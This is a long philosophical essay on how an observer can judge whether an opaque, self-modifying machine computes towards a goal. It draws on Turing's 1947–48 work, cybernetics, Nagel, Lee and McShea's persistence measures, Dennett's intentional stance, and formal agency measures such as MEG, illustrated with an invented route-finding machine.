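# How to judge whether an opaque system is computing towards a goal

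## Turing's self-modifying machine and the question it raises

Some machines change their own procedures while they run. A program may rewrite parts of itself, or training may alter a network of simple units, and after enough changes even the designers may be unable to explain how the machine works. Its results can still look useful. What would then justify the claim that the machine is computing, that the computation serves a goal, and that the goal is the one it had at the start? Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have offered several conflicting answers. The British mathematician Alan Turing described a machine of this sort in 1947, before anyone had built the computer he had in mind.

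### The lecture of 1947

On 20 February 1947 Turing addressed the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947) is mostly about engineering and programming, and discusses machine intelligence only near the end. Copeland, who edited the text for *The Essential Turing* (2004), knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence.

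The ACE was to hold its programs, which Turing called "instruction tables", in the same memory as its numbers. It could therefore do arithmetic on an instruction and then obey the result. In Turing's example, a routine repeats a cycle that brings a number *u* closer to 1/*a* each time, and should leave the cycle once |1 − *au*| is small enough. The machine can calculate a quantity that equals 1 when |1 − *au*| is below 2⁻³¹ and 0 otherwise, and add it to the instruction at the point where the routine either repeats the cycle or leaves it. While the quantity is 0, the instruction is unchanged and the cycle repeats. When the quantity becomes 1, the instruction has a completely different effect and the cycle ends.

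The programmer has foreseen every alteration of this kind. Later in the lecture, Turing asked what would follow if that stopped being true. He agreed with the common remark that computers can only do what people instruct them to do, in the sense that a machine that does anything else has made a mistake. He also agreed that people had so far given machines only jobs thought out in detail, where the user "fully understands what in principle is going on all the time". But he saw no need to keep using them only in that way.

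Turing imagined a machine whose initial instruction tables could occasionally modify themselves if good reason arose. After a while the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", yet an observer would have to admit that the machine was still doing "very worthwhile calculations". It might still be getting the kind of results its users first wanted, but much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when the first instructions went in. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learned a lot from his master and more through his own work, and he felt that one would then have to regard it as showing intelligence.

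Turing made this argument rather quickly. He did not say who would judge the calculations worthwhile, or by what test, and he let the machine change its tables for a "good reason" without explaining what makes a reason good for a machine. He told his audience that self-alteration provides the mechanism for learning from experience, but that this "does not get us very far".

### Machines that begin without a plan

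In the summer of 1948 Turing finished a report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, which Copeland also reprints. The director dismissed it as a schoolboy's essay, and it wasn't published until 1968. The report describes "unorganised machines", which start with hardly any design, unlike the machine of the 1947 lecture, which starts with a table that somebody wrote. The builder connects a number of identical units largely at random. In the simplest type, each unit has two inputs and is in state 0 or 1. At each tick of a central clock, the unit's new state is 1 minus the product of the states its two inputs had at the previous tick.

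Such a machine becomes organised through "interference", Turing's word for signals from outside that change its behaviour. He described a type of network with a switch on every connection and drew one example at random. He said that if four of its switches are set to turn every signal into a 1, and three are set to exchange 0 and 1, one may consider the network a machine for the purpose of passing on signals after a delay of four ticks. Nobody had designed the wiring for that purpose. The word "purpose" belongs to a description that happens to fit the network once the switches are set, and Turing conceded that one man might regard a machine as organised while another regards it as unorganised. He also claimed that networks of this type could do any job, given enough units. Copeland points out that this is false as stated, because no such network can compute an exclusive "or" (one input or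 the other, but not both). A small change to the switches repairs the claim.

Turing trained another type of machine with rewards and punishments. The machine has a table, which he called its character, with an entry for each situation it can be in. Some entries are blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it makes a random choice and records it as tentative. A "pain" signal from the teacher erases all the tentative choices, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Working on paper, Turing added an external memory to one of these machines and trained it into a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure given to it as instructions. He found his technique "perhaps a little disappointing", which is understandable given how he used it. He first kept the machine under continuous punishment and watched thousands of its moves until he had reconstructed its table. He worked out which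 choices to reward and began teaching the machine only after that.

Numerico's *The New Machine* contrasts unorganised machines with the abstract machines Turing defined in 1936. A table of instructions completely fixes an abstract machine's identity, whereas an unorganised machine has an incomplete table and gets its identity from its training. This is a fair reading of much of Turing's report, but he was sometimes stricter. He called talk of a machine modifying itself "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. By his convention, a machine is the relation between its possible configurations at one moment and the next, and this relation cannot change in time. To speak of change, one must divide the machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones, and treat the machine as unaltered while it performs only normal ones. Whether the machine of 1947 has changed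 therefore depends partly on how someone divides its operations.

### A route-finding machine

As an invented example, suppose a machine moves a counter over a grid where some squares are blocked and one open square is marked. Its first table is short and easy to read. The machine writes 0 on the marked square, 1 on each open square next to it, 2 on each unnumbered open square next to those, and so on until it has numbered the counter's square. Then it repeatedly moves the counter to a neighbouring square whose number is lower by one, until the counter reaches the mark. Each number is the square's distance from the mark, so the counter takes a shortest possible route.

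The table also lets the machine rewrite the table itself whenever a change seems likely to save time. After many changes, nobody can follow the table any longer, but the counter still usually reaches the marked square.

### Three questions

Turing's phrase "very worthwhile calculations" assumes that the altered machine is calculating. An *algorithm* is a finite list of definite instructions, each simple enough to carry out without judgement, and a *computation* is the process of carrying one out. Turing made the idea exact in 1936 with his "table of behaviour", which wholly determines what his abstract machine does next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, such a table is equivalent to a modern computer program. By this standard the route machine is still computing, because it has a table even if nobody can read it. The encyclopedia also objects to calling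 computer operations "nonalgorithmic" when nobody explicitly planned them, because Turing regarded his trainable networks as computable and wanted to run them as programs.

When a machine changes only its own table, it is easy to show that it still computes, because the hardware that obeys the table has not changed. Turing distinguished "paper interference", which only gives a machine information, from "screwdriver interference", which replaces its parts. After screwdriver interference, somebody has to show that the new physical arrangement computes at all, and philosophers disagree about what would show it. On a very permissive view, a system computes if some mapping takes its physical states to the states of an abstract computation, step for step, which means that an enormous range of things compute. Shagrir takes a more restrictive view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He holds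 that laptops, smartphones and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties (roughly, their states stand for something), and that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks lack such properties and do not compute. He reports that many philosophers have lately preferred a different, "mechanistic" account. Even a machine that plainly computes something might not be computing a *route* to a goal.

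Whether the computation is directed at anything is a separate question. A *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that gives a system's action in each situation. The "character" in Turing's report is a policy, and everything that acts has one. A *goal* is an outcome towards which the actions tend in some organised way, though accounts of goals differ over what the organisation consists in. A system can follow an orderly policy without having a goal. If the rewritten table sent the counter round the edge of the grid for ever, the machine might do a lot of computing to keep it there, but it would be odd to say that the counter was trying to get anywhere. Turing himself, in 1950, distinguished intelligent behaviour from pointless loops as well as from random behaviour. *Purposive computation* is computation organised towards some outcome, rather than merely an orderly change of state.

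The machine may also not have kept its original goal. Turing wrote that it would "possibly" still be getting results of the type its users first wanted, which allows for a machine whose calculations are worthwhile but no longer the ones anybody asked for. Suppose the mark was in the top right-hand corner on most of the grids. The rewritten table might now take the counter to that corner whether or not the mark was there, and its record of arrivals would look excellent until somebody moved the mark. Or the counter might still reach the mark, but by longer routes than before. In that case, the machine has kept its goal if the goal was to arrive, but not if it was to arrive by the shortest route. The original table fit both descriptions, so nobody had any reason to choose between them.

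All three questions are harder when the system is *opaque*, meaning that nobody can state its procedure in terms they understand, even though they may have a full record of its physical parts. An engineer can print every line of the route machine's table and still not understand its procedure. Opacity therefore depends on who is studying the system, and it can end without any change in the system, when somebody works out the rules. Turing expected learning machines to be opaque normally, writing in 1950 that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside. In the 1948 report he had also suggested that ignorance helps make a thing seem intelligent, so that one man may find it intelligent while another, who has discovered the rules of its behaviour, does not. If purpose worked the same way, the route machine would lose its goal when someone deciphered its table. That is hard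 to believe, which is a good reason to keep the question about purpose separate from Turing's conclusion about intelligence.

Without the answers, people who rely on the machine can't know how far to trust its results on grids where nobody can check them. The answers also bear on whether such a machine has a mind, or whether things can go well or badly for it.

### Behaviour and function

Turing's observer in 1947 cannot follow the tables and can use only the results. A *behavioural criterion* is a test that uses only what a system does, either in situations it meets or in situations an experimenter puts it in. One such test is to move the mark out of the corner and watch where the counter goes, which requires no knowledge of the table.

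Functional criteria instead judge a system by what it or its parts do within some larger working whole, or by what they are for. The word "function" covers both meanings. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* uses the heart to explain the difference. A heart pumps blood, and its contractions also send out pressure waves. On the *causal role* account, associated with the philosopher Robert Cummins, both count as functions because the heart does both within a complex system, regardless of its history. On the *selected effects* account of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, only pumping blood is the heart's function, because earlier hearts were selected for it.

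Selected effects are the best-known way to explain *teleological function*, which is what a part or system is for. A thing can fail at its teleological function. A diseased heart that no longer pumps is still for pumping, which is why people call it defective. Causal roles by themselves give no such standard, so a part that stops contributing to the whole does not count as defective on that basis alone.

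The same distinction applies to each line of the route machine's table. An engineer might discover that one stretch of the rewritten table keeps a running count, and that this count determines which way the counter turns. Steering is then that stretch's causal role, however it got there. The engineer would need something more, such as evidence that earlier rewritings kept the stretch because it shortened the journey, to say that it is *for* steering and would be faulty if it steered the counter into a wall. Conversely, a few lines left over from the first table may now do nothing, even though somebody wrote them to number the squares.

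## Purpose judged by persistence and correction in behaviour

An observer who cannot read the route machine's table can still watch where the counter goes. On one long-standing view this is enough, because purpose is a pattern in behaviour that an outsider can find without opening the system. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave this view its classic form in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The essay came out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they had been trying to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

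### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's input (outside events that change it) and output (changes it makes in its surroundings), not what is inside it. They called any change in an object relative to its surroundings "behaviour", then narrowed this class in stages. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.

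In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admitted that this definition was vague and therefore "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept of purpose because they thought that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Somebody who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses that result, not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically.

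They also denied that every machine is purposeful. A clock has a designer with a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not approach any final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. A torpedo that steers itself towards its target is different, because reaching a goal is part of its own performance. By this standard, users' satisfaction with the route machine does not show that it has a purpose, since people are satisfied with clocks too.

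The torpedo works by *negative feedback*. The gap between its present state and its goal, which engineers call the error, controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light in this way. Suppose the light stands still. The machine senses the angle between its heading and the light, turns to reduce it, then repeats. If the angle is *e* and the machine turns by *ke*, the new angle is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With *k* = 1.5, the machine overshoots to 5 degrees on the other side, then to 2.5 on the first side, but still settles. With *k* = 2.5, the errors grow to 15, 22.5 and nearly 34 degrees on alternate sides, and the machine misses the light.

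The 1943 essay compares this failure to the movements of a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as the glass nears his mouth, until the water spills. In my simplified machine, every correction is in the right direction but is the wrong size, so an observer could identify the goal even though the machine never reaches it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues were less clear about whether purpose always needs feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, because some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. But they also listed purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably too fast for any nerve signal to alter. The two statements are consistent only if a look at the frog before the strike counts as feedback. They called behaviour "teleological" only if the error guides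 it while it is going on. Some of this behaviour is also predictive, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse will be.

### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later tried to describe the pattern more exactly. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) reports that Sommerhoff (1950) required a goal-directed system to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and that Braithwaite (1953) required it to move towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Nagel's account in the 1970s combined two properties. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the same goal from many starting points and by different paths. *Persistence* is the ability to return to course after a disturbance. For example, the sounds of passing whales may draw a homing torpedo off course, but it turns back to the ship when they have gone. Nagel's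 own example, according to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), was the regulation of the blood's water content at 90 per cent.

But a ball in a bowl has both properties. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it away. Nagel thought this was only a simple physical law at work, and to exclude it he adopted a third condition from Sommerhoff, "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the variables involved must be independent, so that any value of one could occur with any value of the other. Something about the system's organisation must then coordinate them.

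A thermostat meets the condition. A cold room may have its heater on or off, and if someone cuts the wire, the room can cool without the heater responding. When the heater does come on in a cold room, the wiring causes it to. By contrast, the force pushing the ball back towards the bottom of the bowl comes from the ball's weight and the slope beneath it. That force is always present when the ball is on the side of the bowl, so no special arrangement is needed to match it to the ball's position.

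This works only if one picks the right variables. The ball's position and velocity are independent, since a ball at a given point may be moving fast or slowly, and in either direction. Yet with a little friction, the velocity changes in a way that brings the ball to rest at the bottom. Described like this, the ball seems to pass the test. One could require, as Nagel did on Lee and McShea's reading, that a goal-directed system have several internal parts that respond to each other. But counting the parts requires looking inside the system, and the view was attractive because it avoided that.

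The 1943 classification excludes the ball more simply. The ball's return is passive because whoever pushed it up the side supplied the energy. But a bird's soaring is passive too, as Rosenblueth and colleagues accepted, because the bird only controls energy that stays outside it. The classification therefore excludes soaring even when the bird is heading for a particular place.

Okasha thinks these attempts have arguably failed, because no version does all three things needed: exclude the ball, pick out a single goal, and allow for goals the system never reaches. He adds that plenty of purposeful human behaviour is neither persistent nor plastic, because people pursue a goal briefly and then change it or give up.

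### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor raised some of these difficulties in a critique of the 1943 essay. The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science published his critique, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object is behaving whenever things move around it. This is true but matters little, because the still object supplies no energy and so is excluded at the next stage of the classification. Taylor's remarks on the word "correlation" matter more. The 1943 essay used the word only once, in defining a goal, and did not explain it, so he took it in the ordinary sense that two things stand in some mutual relation. Almost any outcome then qualifies as a goal. A clock that runs down has been using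 its own stored energy, and it stops at a definite time after sunset, which nobody would call its goal. The obvious reply is that the clock does nothing to correct its course towards that moment, but then the definition relies on negative feedback to identify goals, and the "final condition" adds hardly anything.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that there seemed to be little in their earlier essay to which he did "not emphatically object". He had even objected to their statement that a system may reach a final condition. That statement fits a thermostat poorly, since a thermostat never finishes. *The Things We Do*, a later book on purposeful behaviour, quotes the reply's example of a car following a man. An observer can recognise the pursuit from the car's turns without knowing whether a person or a mechanism is steering.

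Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and he preferred to explain purpose through beliefs and desires. Perry had also looked to the agent's state of mind in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), where he provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation.

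The main question is whether the car's corrections *are* its purpose or only evidence of one. Nagel rejected the idea that goal-directed processes follow an internal program, partly because nobody can observe the program. Okasha makes the related point that this objection confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. If he is right, someone could accept Taylor's conclusion and still learn a lot from watching the car.

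Searches for things that do not exist are the hardest cases for the 1943 definition, because it requires another object and signals from the goal. A knight who looks for the Holy Grail gets no signals from it. Lee and McShea credit this problem to the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who published it in 1959. Okasha gives an example that does not depend on human imagination, in which a salmon may head for the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. A defender could reply that the salmon still gets feedback from some cue it can sense, but then its goal is the cue, not the stream. Nagel's account has a similar weakness. He required that a system be able to find the adjustments that achieve its goal, and Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that this rules out impossible goals.

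Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may instead all involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. This state need not be conscious, and it can represent a stream that does not exist. Finding it would require looking inside the system.

### Measuring a matter of degree

Lee and McShea put aside the search for a definition and tried to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that most people already call goal-directed. Their measure of persistence is

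*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move would do so. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1. The correction *R* depends on the surroundings. On an open grid, a piece level with its goal can move closer in only one of four directions, so *R* is 0.25. If the goal is diagonally away, two of the four moves help and *R* is 0.5.

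To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each journey against its starting distance and fit a straight line with slope *S*. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, so *Q* is 1 if each extra step of starting distance adds one step to the journey, and 0.5 if it adds two.

Lee and McShea applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction and swim again, going longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position every half second and counted a move as good if it went up the gradient. Over most of the channel, persistence was only about 0.04, meaning that roughly 52 moves in 100 were good. A casual observer would probably take such a path for wandering. Lee and McShea measured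 the bias over many moves by many bacteria, and someone watching one system for a few minutes could easily miss it.

The two measures can also rank two systems differently. Lee and McShea imagine one person who nearly always moves towards her goal but in tiny zigzags, and another who mostly drifts and occasionally makes a long, direct dash. The first is more persistent and the second more plastic. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and may be a composite of several properties. But they set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, and counting good moves requires first deciding what the goal is.

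### Guidance from outside

McShea has also proposed an explanation of persistence and plasticity called *field theory*. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that a goal-directed thing always moves within a larger structure, its field, which directs it back whenever it strays. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by tracking the Earth's magnetic field, which is there wherever the turtle wanders. Dung beetles use the light of the Milky Way to roll their balls away from the dung pile in straight lines. They became disoriented when experimenters fitted them with small shields that hid the sky. The beetle's nervous system matters too, but Babcock and McShea hold that it only carries out the guidance. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) adds that goal-directedness in this sense requires no intention.

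The theory counts the ball in the bowl as goal-directed, but only minimally, because the ball is so simple. This avoids the difficulty about independent variables, but it invites the objection that the theory is too broad, which the philosopher Justin Garson has raised against accounts of this kind. Babcock and McShea answer that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which philosophers use freely. The comparison is fair, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular structure is a field. Babcock and McShea count the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field that directs caribou, and they allow that wants and intentions may be fields too. In *Recent Research*, McShea calls the application to wants speculative. According to the John Templeton Foundation's page for *Purpose, Agency and Field Theory*, a project to develop the theory, what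 counts as a directing field needs more work.

*Field goals* (2022) applies the theory to a driverless car that satellite signals guide to a waypoint. The route machine is less straightforward because it writes its own guidance. The numbers that its first table writes on the grid direct the counter from wherever it stands, much as a field would. Babcock and McShea can allow for this, because they require a field to be outside only the thing it guides, which here is the counter. But if the rewritten table no longer writes numbers, somebody would have to find out what has replaced them, and watching the counter might not be enough.

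### Tests for the route machine

An engineer who wants to test the rewritten machine should first stop it from rewriting its table, because Lee and McShea's measures assume that the system's structure stays the same during the measurement. The engineer can then start the counter from many squares, on grids that are new to the machine, and compare each journey with the shortest open route. Suppose that, from squares where only one move in four brings the counter closer to the mark, the machine makes that move 85 times out of 100. Its persistence is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.8. Plasticity needs more care, because a machine that added six pointless moves to every journey would leave the slope of the line unchanged and still score 1.

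The next step is to interfere during a journey, by pushing the counter aside, blocking a square on its route or moving the mark. With the original table, a counter pushed to another numbered square carries on to the mark. But the numbering stopped when it reached the counter's starting square, so a counter pushed much further away has no number to follow. If someone moves the mark, the counter goes to the square where the mark used to be. Anyone who saw only these two failures might conclude that reaching the mark had never been the machine's goal, although somebody wrote the table for that purpose. A system persists only against some range of disturbances, and it can have a goal and still fail outside that range.

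Other tests separate goals that usually go together. The philosopher Larry Wright described plankton that change their depth during the day. Watching them in a lake would not show what they respond to, because daylight normally varies along with other things that matter to them. Experiments with artificial light can show that they keep the light around them roughly constant. The engineer can run a similar test by moving the mark out of its usual corner before a journey begins, or by removing it. If the mark is gone and the counter searches the grid, the machine might still be looking for the mark, even though it is getting no signal from the goal. William Powers's *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, which treats behaviour as control, criticises psychologists for not describing control from the behaving system's point of view. Taking the machine's point of view here means finding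 out what information about the grid reaches it before deciding which quantities to disturb.

If the machine passes every test, the engineer has good reason to expect it to reach the mark in similar conditions, and it would count as goal-directed on most of the accounts in this section. But the results would still fit more than one goal. For example, if a journey always ends when the counter reaches the mark, the machine's goal might be to end the journey, and the engineer would have to make one event happen without the other to find out. Each new test removes some candidates, but Okasha thinks that behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and he doubts that appeals to what the system *would* do can fully solve this problem.

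The results also wouldn't show how the machine finds its way. Experiments that Okasha cites found that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule, choosing their direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in view. Yet they make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and seem to scan the ground and plan the route beforehand. The counter's detours might come from a similar rule or from a stored list of moves, and such a machine could fail on a grid that the rule or list doesn't cover. Once the engineer lets the machine rewrite its table again, all the scores will be for an earlier version.

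## Purpose judged by what best predicts the system

Lee and McShea had to choose a goal before they could count the moves towards it. An observer with no goal in mind could instead compare several descriptions of a system to see which best predicts its behaviour. If the best description includes a goal, that is some reason to think the system has it. Philosophers who accept *interpretationism* make the stronger claim that a system has a goal if and only if attributing the goal to it is the best way to predict and explain what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form, and several groups of computer scientists have since formulated it mathematically.

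### Dennett's three stances

Dennett described three ways of predicting a system. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and expects the system to do what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do what best serves those wants.

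Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the physical and intentional stances on a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, examples they take from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if the room is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple. Their computer is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses a move from the board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but anyone who knows Go can predict a good deal about its play from the short description that it wants to win.

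In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett addressed the objection that a useful description can still be a fiction. He held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anybody has found that description. Suppose the route machine makes 1,000 moves on known grids, and at each point only one of the four possible moves lies on a shortest route. A plain list takes 2 bits per move, or 2,000 bits in all. A second description gives the rule "take the shortest route to the mark" and lists the exceptions. If there are 20 exceptions, each needs 10 bits to identify the move and 2 bits to give its direction, so this description takes 240 bits plus the length of the rule. The rule stays the same length however many moves the machine makes, so it saves more bits as the record grows, even though the machine sometimes breaks it.

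This makes opacity harmless in principle, because the saving depends only on the moves and would be the same whether the table behind them had three lines or a million. Even reading the table might not be an adequate substitute. An engineer with a complete physical record could calculate each move from the one before without noticing that the counter would have reached the same mark by another route if someone had blocked its path. That fact connects journeys that may have little in common physically, and people who rely on the machine need to know it.

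Interpretationists still have to decide whose predictions count. If a pattern is real whether or not anyone has found it, the route machine keeps its goal even after an engineer deciphers its table, and the engineer just gains a second good description. Orseau and colleagues instead make the choice between stances relative to an observer, because it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can use each stance. An engineer who had deciphered the table might then not need the goal to predict the machine, while a colleague who couldn't read the table still would.

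### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, then compares two families of explanation. A *device* is a rule that connects inputs with outputs. An *agent* is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer gives each family an initial probability of one half and updates by Bayes' rule, so that

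*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the agents, and *D* is their probability averaged over all the devices.

The test case was a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's response could depend only on its last move and on what was in the cell ahead of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, and there are around 10¹⁴ fixed rules for responding to them. An agent had one of four goals, one for each balloon, and an unknown rate of error.

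Their formulas show that a winding route can be much stronger evidence of a goal than a straight one. Suppose that a system makes ten moves, each of which is the only best move towards a certain balloon. If the system has a goal, the probability of ten best moves in a row, averaged over all error rates, is 1/11. Dividing by the four possible goals gives about 0.023. If the system is instead treated as a device, the probability that it responds in the same way on all *n* visits to a situation is 6 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)). When all ten moves happen in one situation, as on a straight run through empty cells, this is about 0.0035, and the goal is only about 6.5 times better as an explanation. When the route winds, so that the ten moves fall into five situations with two in each, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the goal is more than 2,000 times better.

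In the experiments, a system that went straight to the magenta balloon was judged an agent at odds of about 940 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but was still judged an agent, at odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach. A system that ran in circles was almost certainly a device. So was one that followed the walls, because "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained its path better than a desire to avoid walls did. One system set off towards one balloon and then went to another. It counted as an agent rather than a device only when the calculation allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Allowing such changes partly answers Okasha's complaint that people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it.

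The result depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If the devices include every possible computer program, one of them is a short program that plans a route to a balloon and follows it. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount, the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute, which weakens this effect. But if agents aren't also penalised for the time they spend planning, nearly everything may look like an agent, and the observer has to penalise goals more heavily to compensate. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

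### Changing the consequences

Orseau and colleagues' calculation uses only what a system does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a rock could therefore count as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stop the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.

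Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and has learned of the change should go left. It should also go left if the experimenter instead keeps the cheese's original probability and raises the probability of slipping to 0.75.

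The experimenter can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse only wanted cheese, it will stop responding to changes in the ice. If it wanted to be on the right-hand square for its own sake, it will keep responding. An engineer could use the same method to find out whether the route machine's goal is to reach the mark or only to end the journey.

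Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reward the same way, because the training process adapts but the resulting policy usually does not.

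Suppose an engineer swaps two wires in the route machine, so that every instruction to move left moves the counter right. The machine may recover if it can rewrite its table, but it will probably fail if the table is frozen. An engineer who freezes the table to measure persistence therefore removes what makes the machine an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

They also prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies every agent in a system and its goal. The proof assumes that agents always respond to a change with the best possible policy, that the experimenter can make any change needed, and that the agents can learn about each change. Few real systems come close to meeting these conditions. Someone must also decide which quantities are ordinary variables and which are "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, that determine how the variables depend on each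 other. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, but the procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

### A score in bits

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a score instead of a yes or no, and they define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as follows:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log₂ π′(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ]

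Here π is the system's actual policy, and *U* is a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents the proposed goal. For each decision, *s* is the information the system has, *d* is the action it takes, and *n* is the number of actions open to it. Each π′ is a prediction of how a system with that goal would behave, and π′(*d* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the action the system took. The logarithm of this probability is 0 for a fully confident, correct prediction and far below 0 for a confident mistake. Subtracting log₂(1/*n*) compares the prediction with a uniform random guess among the *n* actions. Σ sums over the decisions, E averages over what happens when the system follows π, and "max" selects the most successful prediction.

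A prediction that allowed only perfect play would fail on any system that made a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of success that a system could achieve. For each level, they use the most random (maximum-entropy) policy that achieves it, so that they assume no regularity that the goal doesn't require. In a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

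In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse can see where it is and goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives probability 0.8 to the side with the cheese, which requires β to be about 0.69. The score is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28 bits,

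where the final 1 comes from subtracting log₂(1/2). An overconfident prediction of 95 per cent would have scored only about 0.08. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, since no prediction based on the goal improves on a guess, and a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues give the same results in natural logarithms, as 0.19 and 0.69. The scores for separate decisions add up, so ten choices at 80 per cent would come to 2.8 bits. On average, that is evidence of roughly 7 to 1 for the goal over random choice.

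A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score. They kept the simpler version, which measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure in reaching the cheese is an accident.

When nobody knows the system's goal, one can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. But if the utility functions can refer to the system's own actions, every fixed policy gets the maximum score, because one can always say that its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as positions on a grid.

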